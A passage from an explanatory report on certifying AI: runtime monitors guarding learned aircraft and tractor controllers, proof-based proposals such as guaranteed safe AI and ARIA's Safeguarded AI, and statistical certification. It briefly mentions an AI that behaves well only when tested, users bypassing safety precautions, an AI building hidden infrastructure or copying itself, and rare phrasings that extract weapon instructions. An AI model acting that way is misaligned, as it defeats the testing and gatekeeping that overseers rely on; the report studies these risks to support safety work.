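Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of the flight management computer mentioned earlier. On a workstation, each took less than 50 millionths of a second to give advice, while collision-avoidance systems update their advice about once a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

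For the listed inputs, the error rate is exactly zero, which is a stronger result than any statistical bound. A worse network would need more corrections but would be just as accurate once corrected. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds.

The guarantee does not cover inputs that fall between table entries. A real intruder can approach from any angle, but the horizontal table lists angles only every 9 degrees, so the program rounds each angle to the nearest entry. The original system interpolated between entries. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier safety net that used formal verification to cover whole regions between entries, but only for a small part of the horizontal system.

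A production system would be much larger, because a horizontal table for the full range of conditions, including different speeds, would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, compared with 53,792. Even a perfect safety net only reproduces the original table, including any bad advice in it.

The method needs a correct answer for every listed input, so it cannot work for the fuel network or for a camera used to detect runways.

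### Does the learned part escape certification?

Supporters of runtime assurance hope to use components they could never certify. ASTM says these could include programs without the usual development records and parts made for cars. The hope is partly justified, because the proofs about the tractor hold whatever the learned controller does within its acceleration limit.

The proofs cover the guard's design but not its hardware. Suppose the brakes or the distance sensor fail on 1 in 100,000 occasions when the monitor needs them. If the learned controller causes a dangerous approach once every 10 hours, an accident happens about once in a million hours. To reduce that to once in a billion hours, the controller must cause a dangerous approach no more than once every 10,000 hours.

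Showing this takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous approach, by the 3/T rule used earlier for failure rates. That is a lot of testing but feasible, whereas an unguarded controller would need about 3 billion hours. The calculation assumes that the guard does not tend to fail in the same situations as the controller.

ASTM also advises designers to set a limit on false alarms and not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed component. Nobody would want to use a monitor that stops the tractor every few minutes, even if it were safe.

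### Guarding a component that keeps learning

The proofs do not depend on the controller's parameters, so they also cover a controller whose parameters change in service. All 360,000 parameter settings from a ten-hour flight are acceptable if the monitor can recover from the worst command that any of them could produce. Unlike a stability proof for an adaptive controller, this argument requires no model of the learning rule.

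Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example that an FAA software specialist contributed to F3269, in which a monitor guards a small-aircraft autopilot that learns in flight. If the monitor detects an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a second backup. The example illustrates the architecture and is not an approved product. Another contributor had for two decades flown an experimental aircraft with a learning neural network, using a human safety pilot as the backup.

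Online learning weakens the evidence about how often the monitor has to intervene. A controller that passed 30,000 hours of tests may get worse afterward. It may also learn incorrectly while the backup is in control, because the vehicle is then responding to the backup's commands. Designers can stop the controller's learning during a recovery and restore earlier parameters if the monitor intervenes too often.

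### When the guard does not work

**The monitor may depend on the same perception as the component it guards.** Suppose the learned controller and the monitor each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 1,000,000. But if half of each one's misses occur because the sun dazzles a camera they share, both miss at least 1 obstacle in 2,000.

A radar would help the monitor because glare does not affect radar. *GURU* (2026) notes that nuclear engineers also rely on different designs to protect against software faults that identical copies share. In the taxiing demonstration, GPS and the inertial sensors were independent of the camera, but the conventional vision program also needed to see the painted line.

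Some tasks have no independent measurement; a small drone, for example, may have only a camera to detect other aircraft. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports about 80 hours of flight testing of such a system at two outdoor sites, after many simulated encounters. Whatever engineers have proved about the avoidance algorithm, it cannot steer away from an aircraft that the vision software fails to detect. Cofer raises a related doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

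**There may be no safe fallback.** An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a tractor can. In one F3269 example, the fallback is to end a cargo drone's flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable only because the area is unpopulated. During a landing in fog, the pilot may not be able to see the runway, and the backup may have no other way to find it. The aircraft can then climb away and try elsewhere if it has enough fuel.

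ASTM allows a person to be the backup, but people react slowly. If a driver takes 2 seconds to brake instead of half a second, the tractor's threshold rises from 32.7 to 58 metres. A driver who has watched a reliable machine for hours may take even longer, and the proof needs an upper limit on the driver's reaction time.

Frequent switching between the unverified component and its backup may itself be a hazard. A tractor that repeatedly brakes and accelerates could cause a collision with a vehicle behind it. Rapid switching between two controllers can make an aircraft unstable even if each controller would be stable alone. Waiting longer before returning control to the unverified component reduces this risk, but leaves the less capable backup in charge for longer.

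### Assurance levels and what regulators allow

Using a monitor shifts the strict assurance work from the learned component to the parts that guard it. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect, so all three must be at level A for a level A function. They can be much smaller than the learned component, and the usual methods of DO-178C apply to them. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* describes Copilot, a tool that NASA and its partners use to generate monitors from formal specifications.

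The learned component may then qualify for a lower level. ARP4754A, the edition of the systems guideline that F3269 cites, generally lets one of two independent parts of a level A function drop to level C if the other stays at level A. The applicant has to show that the parts are independent, which a shared camera would make difficult. The learned component also still has to be certified, since even level C has 62 objectives.

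ASTM also hopes that developers will be able to upgrade the learned component after approval with little new certification work. This is reasonable for the proofs, but a new version may trigger the guard more often, so the team would have to measure that rate again.

Regulators have not yet accepted the whole argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods Europe is exploring to show compliance. EASA still excludes learned items at levels A and B, and its proposed rules exclude learning in service. A monitor would therefore not by itself get a self-adjusting autopilot approved in Europe. A frozen network at level C or D is a more realistic candidate, but the applicant would have to use the monitor's independence to justify the lower level.

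## Proposals to certify general-purpose AI by proof

Engineers can work out what happens if a cruise-level network or a taxiing controller fails, because each has one narrow task. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model that writes programs, gives advice and plans experiments, has no single function to assess. European aviation guidance also starts from an operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and a system that accepts any request has no obvious range. Some researchers still want general-purpose systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, and hope to use proofs to achieve this.

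### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They propose an alternative, guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

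Suppose a general-purpose AI plans the pumping for a town's water tank, which now holds 500 cubic metres. It proposes to pump in 40 cubic metres every hour for a day.

The world model describes how the AI's output affects the world. Here it might include the rule that the level rises by the amount pumped and falls by the amount the town uses, which is between 30 and 50 cubic metres an hour. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, for instance that the tank always holds between 100 and 900 cubic metres.

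The verifier then tries to prove that the plan meets the specification in the world model. The level can change by at most 10 cubic metres an hour in either direction, so after 24 hours it is between 260 and 740, and the plan passes. A plan to pump only 20 cubic metres an hour would fail, because the level could drop to 80 in hour 14. The list of hourly limits is a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

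The proof covers every pattern of water use within the range and does not depend on how the AI produced the plan. Developers could retrain the AI every night, and the checker would still accept only plans with a valid proof. Like a runtime monitor, this avoids tying approval to one fixed version of the AI.

A verifier may also provide a weaker guarantee than a full proof. If engineers know that a water main bursts on at most 1% of days, the verifier can use that figure to calculate an upper limit on the probability of running low on water. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such limits, and even estimates that approach the true limit with more computation. They want society to decide, ideally by collective deliberation, how much risk is acceptable.

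"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The lowest level has no explicit model. The next levels are, in ascending order, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, learned models of cause and effect, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the highest level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A similar scale for specifications ends with one that encodes everything people might want in every situation.

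### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so people could demand a safety proof for every action an AI recommends, even if they did not understand the AI.

In a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro also proposes proving things about the AI's surroundings: that software has no security holes and that hardware leaks no secrets. Provably secure chips could then limit how much computing power an AI uses and control whether it can copy itself.

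In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also describes a tool that extracts an algorithm from a trained network, writes it as a Python program and proves the program correct in Dafny, a language for verified programs. The example is a network that learned to add numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not only those in the training data. Tegmark concludes that AGI should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are.

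The mathematical argument is right, but it only rules out false proofs. A true proof about a poor model or an incomplete specification would still let a dangerous action through. Calling proof the "only" way also requires showing that no other method could ever give a guarantee, which is much harder than showing that proof is one useful method.

### Where the idea is most plausible

The prospects depend on what the AI produces.

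| Output | World model needed | Specification | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software library | The rules of the programming language or processor | It never reads or writes outside its own memory | AI agents already write such proofs |
| A pumping plan | The tank and the range of water use | The level stays within limits | Good if the range is right |
| A new drug molecule | Human biology | Its toxicity stays below a limit | Poor, because nobody has an adequate model |
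| Advice to a user | The user and everyone the advice may affect | It harms nobody | Very poor, because both model and specification are missing |

Control policies, the rules by which a controller chooses its actions, are in the same category as the pumping plan. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay in a safe region. Proving that a controller meets its specification often does not require a general-purpose AI, but such an AI could design the controller and find the proof.

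### People and society

The water example represents people as a demand for 30 to 50 cubic metres of water an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI and would probably be impossible to interpret. The model instead includes everything people might do, and the verifier checks every case.

This works for the tank because the tank has spare capacity. It works badly for advice, since a user might do almost anything with a chemistry lesson. If the model includes everything a user might do, the verifier will reject nearly every useful answer, and if the model leaves some actions out, someone has to justify the omission.

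A second reply is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is safe in the model then has at least a 0.999ⁿ chance of being safe in reality over *n* steps. That is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee becomes weak for long plans. Engineers also need evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure.

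The third reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that someone can model well enough. This does not follow, because an AI can succeed by noticing and correcting mistakes as it goes, while a proof requires knowing in advance the limits on what could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

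### What counts as harm

Even with a perfect model, engineers would still have to define harm. A specification could forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably read beliefs out of an opaque network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

One of Omohundro's critics shows that the problem arises even among computers. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose a particular series of ordinary requests triggers an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. To prove that the program never sends that series, the programmer would need to know about the bug or have the code of every system the program might contact.

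Omohundro's answer is to prove instead that the server withstands any attacker of a stated kind. This is much more tractable, because the server's owners have its code and know what it should do. But the approach protects only the systems that people have rebuilt and verified. Another critic objected that an AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this was "potentially huge".

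### Models too large to verify

Current verifiers can settle some narrow questions about large image networks, but not broad questions about a language model. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This result alone does not rule out practical verification, because current tools solve many NP-complete problems.

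Supporters mostly reply that nobody has to verify the network, only its output. Omohundro responds similarly to undecidability, arguing that although no tool can verify every program, engineers can design programs that a tool can verify. Checking only the output works when the output is a program or a plan whose effects the formal model covers, but it doesn't help with a conversation. Tegmark's extraction method would deal with the network directly. That could work for addition, which has a short, exact algorithm, but much of what a language model does probably has no such algorithm.

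### Physical systems that depart from their models

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, engineers could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dickson adds that practising engineers have known about such limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading supporters of proof have mostly dismissed them.

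Omohundro replies that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and safe design rules. Even if the laws are complete, they help little, because nobody can use particle physics to calculate how a tank or an aeroplane will behave. One commenter notes that engineers choose different approximations for each problem, fill the gaps with measurements and build in large margins for effects they cannot model. A proof about a physical system therefore depends partly on experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply.

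In the water example, a burst main might drain an extra 60 cubic metres an hour. The level could then fall below 100 in the sixth hour, even though the proof contains no mistake. A monitor that compared the town's water use with the assumed range could raise the alarm within the first hour.

Such remedies are less available in biology. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving biological safety would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, and that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

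### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple designed the largest public test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* that nine teams would work on applications.

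The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire these skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection of a team and moved £18 million into tools that any AI could use.

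ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI if users are free to bypass the gatekeeper. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

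The hardest objections do not apply to cybersecurity. In its call for proposals (May 2026), ARIA argues that an attack made only by sending data to a computer has to exploit the behaviour of code and hardware, which engineers can in principle describe completely. In an earlier American project, verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood expert attackers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But ARIA estimates that attacks made only by sending data cause just 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. The rest comes from methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers.

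ARIA combines proof with adversarial testing because the specification may be incomplete. The call describes eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

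Some of the original work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and is building mathematical models of it with industrial partners. But the programme is no longer mainly a test of whether general-purpose AI can run physical systems under a guarantee. The change was based on urgency and politics as well as mathematics, so it does not show that the original plan was technically impossible.

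### Certifying a black box by sampling

Statistical certification needs neither a world model nor access to the network's parameters. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. A developer then samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The developer repeats the sampling after each update.

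Their example is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in camera images. A method called RoMA takes one image that the network classifies correctly and adds random disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. For each disturbed copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score higher than the correct one.

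Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a wrong answer wins at 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would exceed it about once in a billion times. A thousand samples are too few to show anything so rare, so the estimate depends on assuming that the distribution stays normal far beyond the data. Without that assumption, the same average and standard deviation allow a failure rate of up to 1 in 37.

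A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. With *n* independent images, the chance that the measured average is too low by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*n*t²), so 99% confidence requires about 2.3/t² images.

| Largest error in the average | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion |

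Levy and Perl use aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours for the braking system. Even if each image counted as an hour, a computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to bound the error that tightly. They present the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

The method has been accurate at more modest levels. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. It also came within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures for language models reading text with random typing errors. But the scores in that test often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply.

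The method also measures something narrower than safety. gRoMA examines only images that the network already gets right, so it does not count as a failure a pedestrian the network misses in a clear photograph. The certificate covers future inputs only if they resemble the sampled ones. Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attacks, and suggest a runtime monitor to detect when the system leaves its certified range.

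Excluding attacks is a serious limitation for a language model. Suppose one in a billion ways of phrasing a request makes the model give instructions for a weapon. Random sampling would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker searching deliberately may find it quickly. Trying to prove that all those phrasings are safe would either reveal the dangerous one or rule it out. Nobody has a verifier that could complete such a proof for today's large language models, or a formula that recognises every dangerous answer.
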